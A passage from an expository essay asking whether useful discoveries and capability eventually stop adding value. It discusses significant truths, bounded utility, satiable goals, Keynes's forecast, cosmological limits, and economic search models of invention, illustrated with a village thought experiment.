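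But they can't want all truths equally. If they did, computing 314 trillion digits of pi would be one of the greatest achievements in history, and they could satisfy their curiosity by computing more digits. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at significant truths, because the vast majority of truths aren't worth finding out. For example, you could spend the rest of your life accurately measuring the distances between the objects in your room without learning anything significant.

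So endless knowledge keeps this goal open only if significant truths don't run out, and Kitcher's point doesn't settle whether they do. Suppose the villagers number their theorems in the order they prove them, and the significant ones are those whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Of the first million theorems, 1,000 are significant, or one in a thousand. Of the first trillion, a million are significant, or one in a million. The share of significant theorems keeps shrinking towards zero, but there is always another one to prove. If no theorem after the first 10,000 could be significant, almost every theorem would still be trivial, but there would be only 100 significant ones.

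We can't tell from Gödel's theorem which case we are in, because his method mostly produces open statements that nobody had wondered about. Some open statements do interest mathematicians, such as the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it, and mathematicians have long argued about whether to look for new axioms that would.

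Kitcher thinks significance depends on people's interests. He compares science to map-making. A map for hikers and a map for sailors leave out different things, and no ideal atlas could be complete for every purpose. People will need new maps as long as their interests keep changing, but if those interests settle, the villagers might one day have every map they want. Whether knowledge is a satiable goal therefore depends partly on whether people's interests ever stop changing, and Deutsch denies that they do.

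One could instead value novelty itself. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to love carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor way to spend eternity, even for someone who enjoys it, because a good life should include challenges that teach us something new, and carving another table leg does not. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines minds that have nearly all our values but never get bored. They might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, and he thinks almost everything worthwhile about the future would be lost.

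The carver is content, and by his present standard he is missing nothing, even if a reader today would not want to carve table legs forever. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore persuasive only to people who already value novelty, though that is probably most people. It is also a better argument for learning than for discovery, because a challenge can be new to you even if someone else met it a thousand years ago. A village could give each generation complex and novel lives by hiding the answers that earlier generations found. Discovery would matter more if lives were very long or minds kept growing. Yudkowsky points out that people who become smarter get bored sooner but can take on challenges they couldn't have understood before.

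If knowledge is a final goal and significant truths don't run out, inquiry always stays worthwhile. New capability can stay useful too, because curious people could use a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. But it wouldn't make the villagers better fed, warmer or healthier. Attainable value also needn't grow without limit. The villagers might care about knowledge only up to a point, so that they would welcome each significant truth but never give up the granary for all of them together.

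### When people can't be sure they have what they want

So far the villagers have known that their goals are met, but a real civilization would have to find this out and could be wrong. It might also lose what it has. Ramsey thought his theory's most serious omission was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy savings. A village at Bliss still has a practical reason to investigate if research could reveal a hidden illness or a coming disaster.

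We can get a rough idea of how quickly this reason weakens from a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose the villagers think every century carries the same risk of a disaster they haven't foreseen, but have no idea how large that risk is, so they begin by treating every level from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* centuries without such a disaster, the chance of one in the next century is

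1/(*n* + 2).

After 98 centuries without a disaster, the chance of one in the next century is 1%, but the chance of at least one over the next 98 centuries is still almost exactly 50%.

The calculation assumes there is some risk. If the villagers had started with even odds that there was no unforeseen threat, 98 quiet centuries would leave only a 1% chance that there is one. The chance of it striking in the next century would be 1% of that, or 0.01%.

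| Quiet centuries so far | Chance of disaster next century if some risk certainly exists | Chance if the villagers began with even odds of no risk at all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 1% |
| 98 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

How much the reason to investigate weakens therefore depends heavily on whether the villagers ever took seriously the idea that they had nothing left to fear, but it never disappears in either column. A village with a full granary also loses almost nothing by sending ten people to watch for comets, whereas a hungry village loses the food they would have grown. For the satisfied village, even a 1 in a million chance of danger might justify the watch.

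A past without disasters is weaker evidence about how likely the worst ones are, as Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom explain in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Anyone who looks back over history belongs to a population that survived it, so people will never find a total catastrophe in their own past, however common such catastrophes are.

Mistakes about whether goals are already met may be easier to rule out, at least at first. Suppose the villagers think there is a 50% chance that some unnoticed illness is shortening their lives. If there is one, each thorough medical survey has a 50% chance of finding it. After ten surveys that find nothing, the chance that they have missed an illness is about 1 in 1,000.

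But the surveys may all have the same blind spot. If the original 50% included a 1% chance of an illness that no survey of this kind could detect, the overall chance would fall to about 2% and stay there, even after a thousand surveys. To lower it further, the villagers need a new kind of instrument, such as a microscope, and they may have to learn some physics to build one. This is the best practical argument for research with no obvious use, since nobody can list in advance the discoveries that would expose a blind spot. It doesn't justify every kind of research, though, and computing more digits of pi, for example, is very unlikely to help.

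Research can also create the dangers it is meant to find. A laboratory that studies plagues might release one, and a new source of energy might be used to make a weapon. If a village's chance of an unforeseen disaster has fallen to 1 in 10,000 per century, building the laboratory would make the village less safe unless the laboratory removed more than it added to that risk.

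## Which fixed goals can be completely satisfied

Feeding everyone in the village is a satiable goal, unlike growing as much grain as possible. The argument from bounded utility applies only to goals that people can meet completely, or at least goals whose value has a ceiling.

### Enough, and as much as possible

The philosopher Joseph Raz drew this distinction for moral and political principles in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). By the definition Huseby (2017) quotes, a principle is satiable if "the demands the principles impose can be perfectly met". According to Edward's *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* (2022), Raz thought that people could completely fulfil a duty to make others happy but not a duty to maximise pleasure. He criticised utilitarians for confusing the two.

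Raz believed that all the fundamental principles of morality and politics are satiable. Edward objects that this conflicts with Raz's later discussion of a lifeguard who sees three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and can't reach both groups. Raz held that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and that saving three comes closer to this than saving two. Edward argues that someone who accepts demands nobody can meet can't rule out insatiable principles at the foundation of morality.

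A goal that can be completely satisfied can still be out of reach. A lifeguard trying to save five people can do no better than saving all five, but can save only three by swimming. With a fast enough boat, the lifeguard could save everyone, and a second boat would add nothing.

People may also stop while more would still add value. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses an example from Michael Slote. You aren't hungry after a good lunch, but you would enjoy a free chocolate bar that is nearby. Hurka finds it attractive to say that you may settle for what you have, at least when the value at stake is something like happiness. If the chocolate would still make your day better, you have chosen to stop short of the attainable value. If the day would be no better by your own standard, attainable value has already stopped rising. Somebody who only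 saw you turn the chocolate down couldn't tell which was true.

### Keynes's forecast

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel regardless of other people's situation, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying those needs would raise them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would prefer to put their energy into something other than getting richer. This resembles Slote's stopping point more than Raz's, since more goods might still benefit people somewhat.

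Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the more advanced countries would live four to eight times as well as in 1930. An eightfold rise over that period takes growth of only about 2.1% a year. He thought humanity might by then have solved its economic problem, or be close to solving it, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour working week because he thought people were so used to striving that they would need some work to be contented, not because he had calculated that fifteen hours would produce enough. He suggested sharing out whatever work was left in three-hour shifts.

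Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, which attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since then. If that is right, many people have never been able to find out whether they would stop working once they had enough. Hours might also have stayed up because people preferred new goods to leisure, or because they were competing for rank. Keynes also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. The length of the working week is therefore poor evidence about whether anyone's absolute needs can be satisfied.

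### Needs that stop and needs that come back

People can have enough food, just as they can have enough warmth. Economists usually assume that people prefer more of a good to less, but Sandberg and Manheim point out that this can only hold over a limited range of quantities, since adding more blueberries eventually causes problems.

A cure for a particular disease works the same way. Before anyone discovers it, the limit is knowledge, as it was for Rothschild. Afterwards, the limit is the supply of doses. Once every patient can have a cure that always works, a second cure could only be cheaper or more pleasant, so capability has saturated for that disease.

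Other needs recur even when people have nothing left to learn about meeting them. The villagers may know everything useful about thatching, but the straw still rots, so they need a steady supply of straw and labour.

Survival also has to be secured repeatedly, but the value of new knowledge depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose a village has a 1% chance each century of being destroyed by a disaster, and can make a series of discoveries that each cut the remaining risk by 90%.

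| Discoveries made | Risk per century | Chance of surviving the next century | Average time until disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 100 centuries |
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 centuries |
| 2 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 10,000 centuries |
| 3 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 100,000 centuries |

If villagers care only about surviving the next century, the first discovery raises their chance by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009, so they soon have almost nothing left to gain. But if they want the village to last as long as possible and value every century equally, each discovery is worth ten times as much as the one before.

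Nobody can meet the goal of surviving for ever if physicists are right that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could keep thinking indefinitely on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. Sandberg and Manheim explain that accelerating expansion would prevent this, because it leaves faint radiation that never cools below a certain temperature, and a civilization with finite resources couldn't keep correcting the resulting errors indefinitely. Krauss and Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilization in such a universe must eventually end, although they allow that life or information might somehow escape into another region. People who wanted to last as long as possible would eventually run short of usable energy, whatever they knew.

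### Being ahead and being safe

Suppose two families each want the taller tower. A stronger mortar lets them both build ten metres higher, but the same family is still ahead. Neither can safely ignore the mortar, because the other might use it. New capability therefore stays useful to each family indefinitely, even though it achieves nothing for the two together and uses up bricks. The contest ends only when one of them runs out of materials or gives up.

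Security is different because two rivals can both be safe. Imagine two villages that each want ten guards, plus *k* more for every guard the other village has. If *k* is less than 1, both are satisfied when each has

10 / (1 − *k*)

guards. That is 20 each when *k* is ½, and 100 each when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, no numbers satisfy both villages. Every time one adds guards, the other adds at least as many, until one of them has nobody left to post.

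New knowledge can raise or lower *k*. A stone wall lowers it by letting one guard hold off several raiders, and a catapult raises it by knocking down walls. So a discovery can make it possible or impossible for both villages to satisfy the goal of security completely. People who expect capability to stop being useful once everyone is comfortable have to assume that defence will continue to take fewer resources than attack.

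A rival can also make improvements in a capability stop helping sooner. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) considers civilizations that spread through space as fast as they can to gather resources. If a young civilization can already see another one expanding, even very far away, it will almost certainly end up with less than it could have gathered alone. Faster travel would help it only up to a point, presumably because the other civilization set out earlier and would be faster too.

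### When more is always better

Some people think that twice as many happy lives would be twice as good, however many there are already. Their goal is linear in resources, meaning that doubling the matter and energy they have doubles the value of the best outcome they could achieve. The most value they can attain is the quantity of resources multiplied by the value of the best use of each unit. In a finite accessible universe, both quantities are limited, so the attainable value is too, even though the goal itself has no upper limit.

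Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent today at the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion of space is accelerating. That region contains less than 5% of the observable galaxies. (Sandberg and Manheim put the edge at 14.5 billion light years, which would make the region's volume about a third smaller.) In roughly 150 billion years, not even light will be able to cross from our group of galaxies to the next.

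In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) count 20 billion galaxies in the region. By a linear standard, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

Each year of delay currently shrinks the region's radius by about one light year and puts three or four galaxies out of reach. But waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, so somebody with a linear goal should be willing to wait that long for a discovery that made each remaining galaxy 0.03% more valuable. For now, then, knowing what to do with resources could matter much more than gathering them quickly.

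Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gains from such knowledge could be enormous. By a linear standard, each region counts separately, so some arrangement of matter must yield the most value for the resources it uses. The best outcome repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect it to be far better than nearly any other use of the same resources, much as a few books sell far better than the rest.

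Their direct evidence for this is thin. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, but they doubt he meant it literally. They also mention a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. This is some evidence of how unequal human experiences are, but very little evidence of what other arrangements of matter could do.

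If a best possible arrangement exists and people find it, research into better ones becomes useless, and only resources then limit what they can attain. A linear goal might keep knowledge valuable for a very long time, but not forever.

For people who wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, each new theorem would count in itself, but they could keep only so many at once. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the reachable universe could store at most 8.3 × 10^121 bits, which is room for about 10^116 theorems if each one and its proof took a million bits. If they didn't need to keep the theorems they had proved, they could continue until their energy ran out.

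Someone might try to escape these limits by ranking one good infinitely above another, so that no number of loaves could make up for a life. Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can express even this ranking when each good has a maximum quantity. Suppose there can be at most nine lives, nine loaves and nine flowers, and the villagers put any life above all the loaves and any loaf above all the flowers. If a life scores 100, a loaf 10 and a flower 1, the scores rank every combination correctly, and none exceeds 999. (Their own formula would give a life a score of only 82, which is too low, because nine loaves and nine flowers come to 99.)

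All these limits depend on current physics. Ord warns that they may not hold if the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating. Sandberg and Manheim agree that people could then go on acquiring matter, but add that matter would also have to last, which current theories don't predict.

With unlimited resources, attainable value can have no maximum. Keynes retells a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a professor owes his tailor £2,000 and offers to double it if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees every year and never gets paid. If waiting is always better and time never runs out, there is no best year to collect. In a finite universe, there would be a last year in which the tailor could ask for the money.

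### How near the best a good future comes

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare futures, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They define the best feasible future as one that is better than 99.99% of possible futures, weighted by how likely each is. They call a future mostly great if it scores more than 0.5. Many likely futures are mostly great by an easygoing standard, even if nobody makes a special effort to bring about the best one, but hardly any are by a fussy standard.

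How easily a bounded standard can be mostly satisfied depends on what the bound applies to. Suppose a civilization could produce up to 999 units of good things, and that *x* units are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). If people count only what their own civilization produces, they get most of the value from the first few units. But if they count everything good in the universe, and a million units already exist elsewhere, the curve is almost straight over the range they can affect, so each unit they add is worth about as much as the last.

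| Share of resources used well | Value by a linear standard | Value by a bounded standard for what the civilization adds | Value by a bounded standard for the whole universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

The value of a future also depends on how we count the bad things in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad. If we subtract the bad unit from the good ones before applying the same formula, the first future is better, at 0.9 against 0.83. If we value good and bad separately, the ten good units are worth 0.91 and the bad unit subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.41, so the second future is much better. With the separate method, even a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of a very large civilization.

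Subtracting the bad from the good first is more forgiving but also has strange results. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy solar system could move the total from no better than extinction to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible standards are easygoing. They acknowledge that this seems odd, since someone with a linear standard would give up a future with a hundred billion free and happy people around the Sun for a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

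Their argument concerns how narrow the target is, not whether there is always a better one. A civilization with a fussy standard could use new knowledge for much longer than one that was easily pleased, but it could still reach its target and have nothing left to learn about it. A narrow target also isn't necessarily hard to hit. The follow-up essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

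### When only some people have enough

Keynes expected that after most people had enough, many would still "blindly pursue wealth", and that everyone else would simply stop applauding them. He may have been too relaxed about these people. Suppose ninety-nine of a village's hundred families have everything they want, and the last wants to put up as many statues of its founder as possible. A new way of quarrying stone is no use to the ninety-nine, but the last family can use it at once. Capability has therefore reached its useful limit for almost everyone in the village, but not for the people most likely to use more of it.

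Such differences can grow. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that if whoever arrives first can claim the resources of space, a few people especially willing and able to grab them could end up in control. Contented people have little reason to join the rush. If the statue builders started with a hundredth of their neighbours' resources and increased them by 1% a year while everybody else's stayed the same, they would catch up in about 460 years.

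The two sides could also bargain. By the figures in the table, people with a bounded standard for their own contribution could keep 1% of the resources and still get 91% of the value they could ever attain. The other 99% could go to someone with a linear goal, who would then get 99% of what they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such trades might let people with very different values each achieve most of what they care about.

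However, the statue builders would then have ninety-nine times as much as the contented families. If they later decided they wanted the last 1% too, the families might be unable to stop them. So the families would need a way to enforce the bargain before they handed anything over, or they would have to keep up with discoveries they had no other use for.

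## How quickly useful discoveries become rare

If useful discoveries were about to become rare, the contented families would have little reason to keep pace with the statue builders. They can't use the argument from bounded utility to predict this, because it limits how many large gains there can be but not when they occur. Economists who want to estimate the timing usually treat discovery as a search in which people try one thing after another and keep the best.

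### Counting records

Suppose the villagers test new strains of wheat one at a time and can't tell in advance how good each will be. They can always go back to the best strain they have found, so a new strain helps only if it is better than all the earlier ones. We'll call such a strain a record.

The first strain is automatically a record. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of being better than the first, the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. After *N* trials, the villagers should expect

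1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

records, which is close to ln *N* + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, uses this sum to work out how many inventions would be good enough to patent. It comes to about 10 records in ten thousand trials, 14 in a million and 28 in a trillion.

The count is the same whether the strains differ a little or a lot, as long as no two are exactly equal and every trial is an independent draw from the same range of possibilities. Trammell's co-author Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares it to the weather in Palo Alto. If the climate is steady, then after *K* days of measurements, the chance that the next day will be the hottest yet is about 1/*K*. An unusually hot day early on makes the wait for the next record longer.

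Long stretches without a record are therefore normal. A village that has tested 1,000 strains has a 50% chance of finding no record in the next 1,000, because the best of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half. It has a 10% chance of finding none in the next 9,000. Such a stretch would be just as likely if better strains existed without limit, so it would not show that the villagers had found everything worth finding.

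### The upper tail

The value of a record depends on the upper tail of the distribution, or how common extremely useful discoveries are compared with merely good ones. This value differs greatly across three simple cases.

In the first, usefulness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The second has an exponential tail, where the chance that a strain's usefulness exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*), so each extra unit of usefulness makes a strain about 2.7 times as rare. The third has a power-law, or Pareto, tail, where the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. Doubling the usefulness makes a strain four times as rare, however useful it already was.

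| Trials | Expected records | Average best, even spread | Average best, exponential tail | Average best, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.99 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.9999 | 9.8 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.999999 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

With the even spread, the average best is *N*/(*N* + 1), and each record closes half of the remaining gap on average. With the exponential tail, each record adds 1 on average, so that column matches the number of records. With this power-law tail, each record doubles the best on average.

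After a hundred trials, villagers with the even spread have only 1% left to gain. With the power-law tail, they would be a hundred times better off after a million trials than after a hundred. The exponential case is in between. The wheat can improve without limit, but going from 18 to 19 takes 2.7 times as many trials as going from 17 to 18.

### Steady growth from an ever larger search

In the United States, research employment rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) explains this with a search model. Researchers draw production techniques at random and patent a technique if it improves on the best one found so far.

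Each doubling of the total number of trials adds about 0.7 of a record. To keep finding about 0.7 of a record per generation, each generation must therefore run as many trials as all earlier generations combined. Such a search would produce patents at a constant rate while the number of researchers grew.

Steady percentage growth also requires each record to improve on the previous best by the same percentage on average, however good that best already is. Kortum proves that only a power-law tail has this property. If the chance that a trial exceeds *x* is 1/*x*^β, productivity's growth rate eventually equals the growth rate of the total number of trials, divided by β. For example, if β is 2 and the total number of trials grows by 4% a year, productivity eventually grows by 2% a year.

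Paying for all these trials remains worthwhile in the model because the population is growing, so each new technique has more users and its patent is worth more. Kortum notes that if the population and its skills stopped growing, the economy would reach a state where nobody chose to do research and productivity stopped rising. Better techniques would still exist, since a power-law tail always contains them, but searching for them would no longer be profitable.

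When Kortum sets the tail to match estimates of how strongly productivity responds to research, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. Most of the growth must then have come from something else, so inferring the tail's shape from growth figures requires caution.

### Combining old ideas

A village can cross the strains it has instead of waiting for new ones to turn up. Ten strains can make 45 different pairs and a hundred can make 4,950, and each successful cross adds another possible parent. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas this way, comparing their development to the work of an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates plants. The possible crosses soon far outnumber those the station can plant. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to think of potential ideas than by our ability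 to turn them into usable ones.

Jones allows recipes with any number of ingredients. Each ingredient is either included or left out, so *N* ingredients make 2^*N* recipes, and 233 ingredients make more recipes than there are atoms in the galaxy. Most of these will be awful, a point the economist George Akerlof is said to have raised at a seminar by asking whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

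But if only the best recipe matters, a very large number of bad ones does no harm, provided people can dismiss them quickly. If people have explored *N* ingredients, they can combine them into *K* = 2^*N* recipes. With an exponential tail, the usefulness of the best recipe grows like ln *K*, which is about 0.69 × *N*. If *N* grows by 2% a year, so does the usefulness of the best recipe. Jones therefore gets steady growth without Kortum's assumption of a power-law tail.

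He also works out what happens with other tails, including those of the normal distribution (the bell curve), the lognormal distribution (in which a quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve) and the Gompertz distribution (which demographers use to model how long people live).

| Upper tail | How the best of *K* recipes grows | Result if ingredients increase by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | like a power of *K* | explosive growth |
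| Lognormal | more slowly than any power of *K*, but faster than any power of ln *K* | growth that keeps accelerating |
| Exponential | like ln *K* | 2% a year |
| Normal | like the square root of ln *K* | 1% a year |
| Gompertz | like ln(ln *K*) | the same amount every year, so the growth rate falls towards zero |

Growth therefore still depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. Combinations produce steady growth for exponential, normal and similar distributions, but a slightly fatter tail would make growth explode and a thinner one would make it fade.

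The researchers in Jones's model must find the best of an astronomical number of recipes. He suggests that only the good ones take much time to evaluate, and compares the researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without considering most of the possible lines of play. This is plausible for a recipe like chicken ice cream, which anyone can reject without making it, but less plausible for drugs, because a promising compound and a useless one may look similar until someone tests them.

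The assumption that recipes are independent draws seems more doubtful. A soup with an extra pinch of salt is a different recipe, but it will taste much like the original. Jones recognises that recipes that share many ingredients may be similarly useful, and thinks his result would probably hold if the similarity faded quickly as recipes became more different.

If the similarity doesn't fade, the best recipe can be far less useful. Suppose there are 1,000 ingredients and usefulness has an exponential tail. If all 2^1000 recipes are independent draws, the best has an average usefulness of about 694. If each recipe is only as useful as its best ingredient, there are only 1,000 independent draws, and the best averages about 7.5. Hanson's point about close substitutes is a reason to expect something nearer the second case, at least for songs and stories.

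### If usefulness has a maximum

A maximum doesn't affect how many records people should expect. A million draws from the even spread still produce about 14. The villagers will always find another if they keep looking, but they would need extremely precise scales to notice the improvement.

In Kortum's model, an upper limit on productivity would eventually end growth. Until the best technique came close to that limit, productivity would grow nearly as it would without one. If the limit were a thousand times today's productivity, growth of 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach it.

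Suppose there were a limit to how good a plant could be. Once the best plant at Weitzman's research station was close to that limit, trying more crosses would be worth very little, even though the station would still have far more of them than it could plant.

Jones's theorem about steady growth requires usefulness to have no maximum. If there is a maximum, combining ingredients makes progress run out sooner. Suppose *N* ingredients give 2^*N* independent recipes, each equally likely to have any usefulness between 0 and 1. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and so roughly halves the gap between the best recipe and the maximum. With twenty ingredients, the gap is about a millionth.

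Even if productivity has no maximum, its value to people might have one. Suppose productivity has a power-law tail with β at 1, so a technique's productivity exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*, and the villagers value productivity *x* at 1 − 1/*x*, as in the earlier income examples. The chance that a technique's value exceeds *v* is then 1 − *v*, which is the even spread. After 99 techniques, the villagers can expect to have 99% of the maximum value. But if the number of trials kept growing at a steady rate, productivity would too, so measuring only output would not reveal that the gains in value were shrinking.

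### When to stop searching

So far the villagers have searched for as long as they could. But trials use up land and labour, so they may do better to stop.

Suppose each trial costs 0.005, usefulness has the even spread from 0 to 1, and the best strain so far is worth *x*. The next strain has a 1 − *x* chance of being better, and if it is better, it will improve on *x* by (1 − *x*)/2 on average. One more trial is therefore worth

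(1 − *x*)²/2.

At *x* = 0.8 this is 0.02, four times the cost, so the villagers should carry on. At *x* = 0.9 it is 0.005, which equals the cost. Once they have a strain worth 0.9 or more, they should stop, even though better ones exist.

Each trial has a 10% chance of producing such a strain, so they will need ten trials on average, at a total cost of 0.05. The strain they end up with will be worth 0.95 on average. If trials were a hundred times cheaper, they would keep going until they found a strain worth at least 0.99, which would take a hundred trials on average.

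The villagers would also stop if usefulness had no maximum.

| Distribution | Stop once the best reaches | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Exponential tail | 5.3 | 200 |
| Power-law tail with β = 2 | 200 | 40,000 |

*A Nonsequential R & D Search Model* calls the stopping point the reservation technology level. In that model, managers search less intensively as their technology improves, because they become less likely to find something better. They search more intensively if they can use what they find for longer. For example, a village that expects to sow its wheat for a hundred years can spread the cost of a trial over a hundred harvests.

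A larger population has the same effect, because more people can use each discovery. If the benefits to each of a hundred villages count equally, a trial that costs 0.005 in total costs each village only 0.00005. So a civilization may resume a search it sensibly abandoned when it was smaller.

The claim that useful discovery has ended could therefore mean either that almost nothing better remains to be found or that finding something better would take more resources than it is worth. Someone who saw only that research had stopped could not tell which was true.

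### What the research figures show

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure how much harder discovery had become. They defined research productivity as the growth rate that research produced divided by the number of researchers. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in other fields and in the economy as a whole.

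These figures are good evidence that the same percentage improvement has needed more and more research. Kortum's model implies the same pattern even when there is no limit to how good techniques can get, so the figures are not evidence of a maximum. In the model, with a fixed number of researchers, each year's trials become a smaller fraction of all the trials so far. The yearly percentage gain therefore shrinks and research productivity falls towards zero, even though the best technique keeps improving.

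Patent counts give some indication of how quickly useful discoveries become rare. In Kortum's model, a constant number of patents each year is enough for steady economic growth, because each patent is a percentage improvement on average. The number granted to American inventors fitted this reasonably well for a long time, at about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019, according to Jones, the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. If these were all improvements of the size Kortum assumed, economic growth should have increased eightfold, which it plainly hasn't.

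In Jones's own model, the typical new idea is only slightly better than the previous best, so steady growth takes more and more ideas. He finds that this fits the figures better. Patenting rose between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of the 129 fields he examined, and academic publications have grown 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970. But the fit is far from perfect. The number of breakthrough patents, which other researchers identified by their wording and their influence on later patents, was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Changes in patent law may also mean that a recent patent represents a smaller achievement than an old one.

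People often reply that the evidence of decline comes from following the same fields for too long. Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, accepts that some areas of innovation may slow down but thinks history gives us reason to expect new ones. Evenson and Kislev (1976) allowed for something similar in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, an early search model in which applied researchers search a given distribution and basic research shifts it. If effort on both is constant, the pace of technological change eventually depends on the progress of basic knowledge. In the village, years of disappointing wheat trials might end when somebody worked out how plants inherit their traits.

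### Product lines that run out

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) puts the reply into a model of the whole economy. In the model, existing firms gradually improve their products until they run out of improvements. New firms do the research that creates a different product, which can then be improved in turn. Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex cameras. As the opportunities in film ran out, digital cameras opened up new opportunities in sensors and software.

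In the model fitted to American data, each improving product line has about a 23% chance per year of reaching the point where its firm can improve it no further, so improvement lasts a little over four years on average. Output per person still grows by 2% a year. Improvements to existing products contribute 1.78 percentage points and greater variety contributes 0.33, while new products subtract 0.11 because they start below average quality. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, the economy would still grow by 1.78% a year, whereas in Kortum's model growth would eventually stop.

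Whether product quality keeps growing depends on the quality at which new products start. Aghion and colleagues assume that a new product's quality is a fixed fraction of the current average (87% in their calibration), so progress on old products carries over to new ones. They acknowledge that if new products always started from the same fixed level, quality growth would stall, because each gain would disappear when its firm left the market. Living standards would then keep rising only through growing product variety.

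They cite evidence of this carrying-over. Later groups of new American factories have been more productive than earlier ones, and improvements by existing firms accounted for about three quarters of productivity growth from 2003 to 2013. This supports the assumption for recent decades, but the model applies it to every future product line.

Each new line must also offer as much room for improvement as the last. Imagine a series of lamp types, each starting out as good as the previous one was at its best. If every type can become 50% better before it reaches its limit, lamps can keep improving without end. But if the first type can improve by 50%, the second by 25%, the third by 12.5% and so on, no lamp will ever be more than about 2.4 times as good as the first one was initially, even if inventors never run out of new types. Data on the first few types might not be enough to distinguish the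 two cases if the room for improvement varied a lot between types.

A new product line also does not have to be a new kind of good. Digital cameras were a new product line, but people had already been taking pictures for more than a century.

### Why the far tail stays hidden

Even with a lot of data on past discoveries, it is hard to settle whether usefulness has a maximum, because the answer depends on discoveries much better than any that people have made.

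Suppose two villages each test a million strains. In the first, usefulness has an exponential tail with no upper limit. In the second, the tail is the same but stops at 30. The best strain in either village will probably have a usefulness of about 14. The chance that the first village finds a strain above 30 is only about 1 in 10 million, so the two villages' results will almost certainly look alike. They would need about ten trillion trials to have a reasonable chance of telling the two cases apart.

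If a statistician fitted curves to the best strains, one that stops at 30 would fit the million results essentially as well as one that never stops. To choose between them, the village would need another reason, such as knowing what limits the growth of wheat. Biologists might be able to explain that, but it is much harder to see how anyone could find a similar reason for every useful thing that people could ever discover.

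Trial data can fail to reveal very valuable strains as well as limits. Suppose one strain in a billion is worth 1,000. A million trials would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one, so the village would probably never suspect that it existed. Finding such a strain would take about a billion trials on average. At 0.005 per trial, the search would cost about 5 million, or 5,000 times what the strain is worth, so the villagers would be right to stop looking even if they knew all this.

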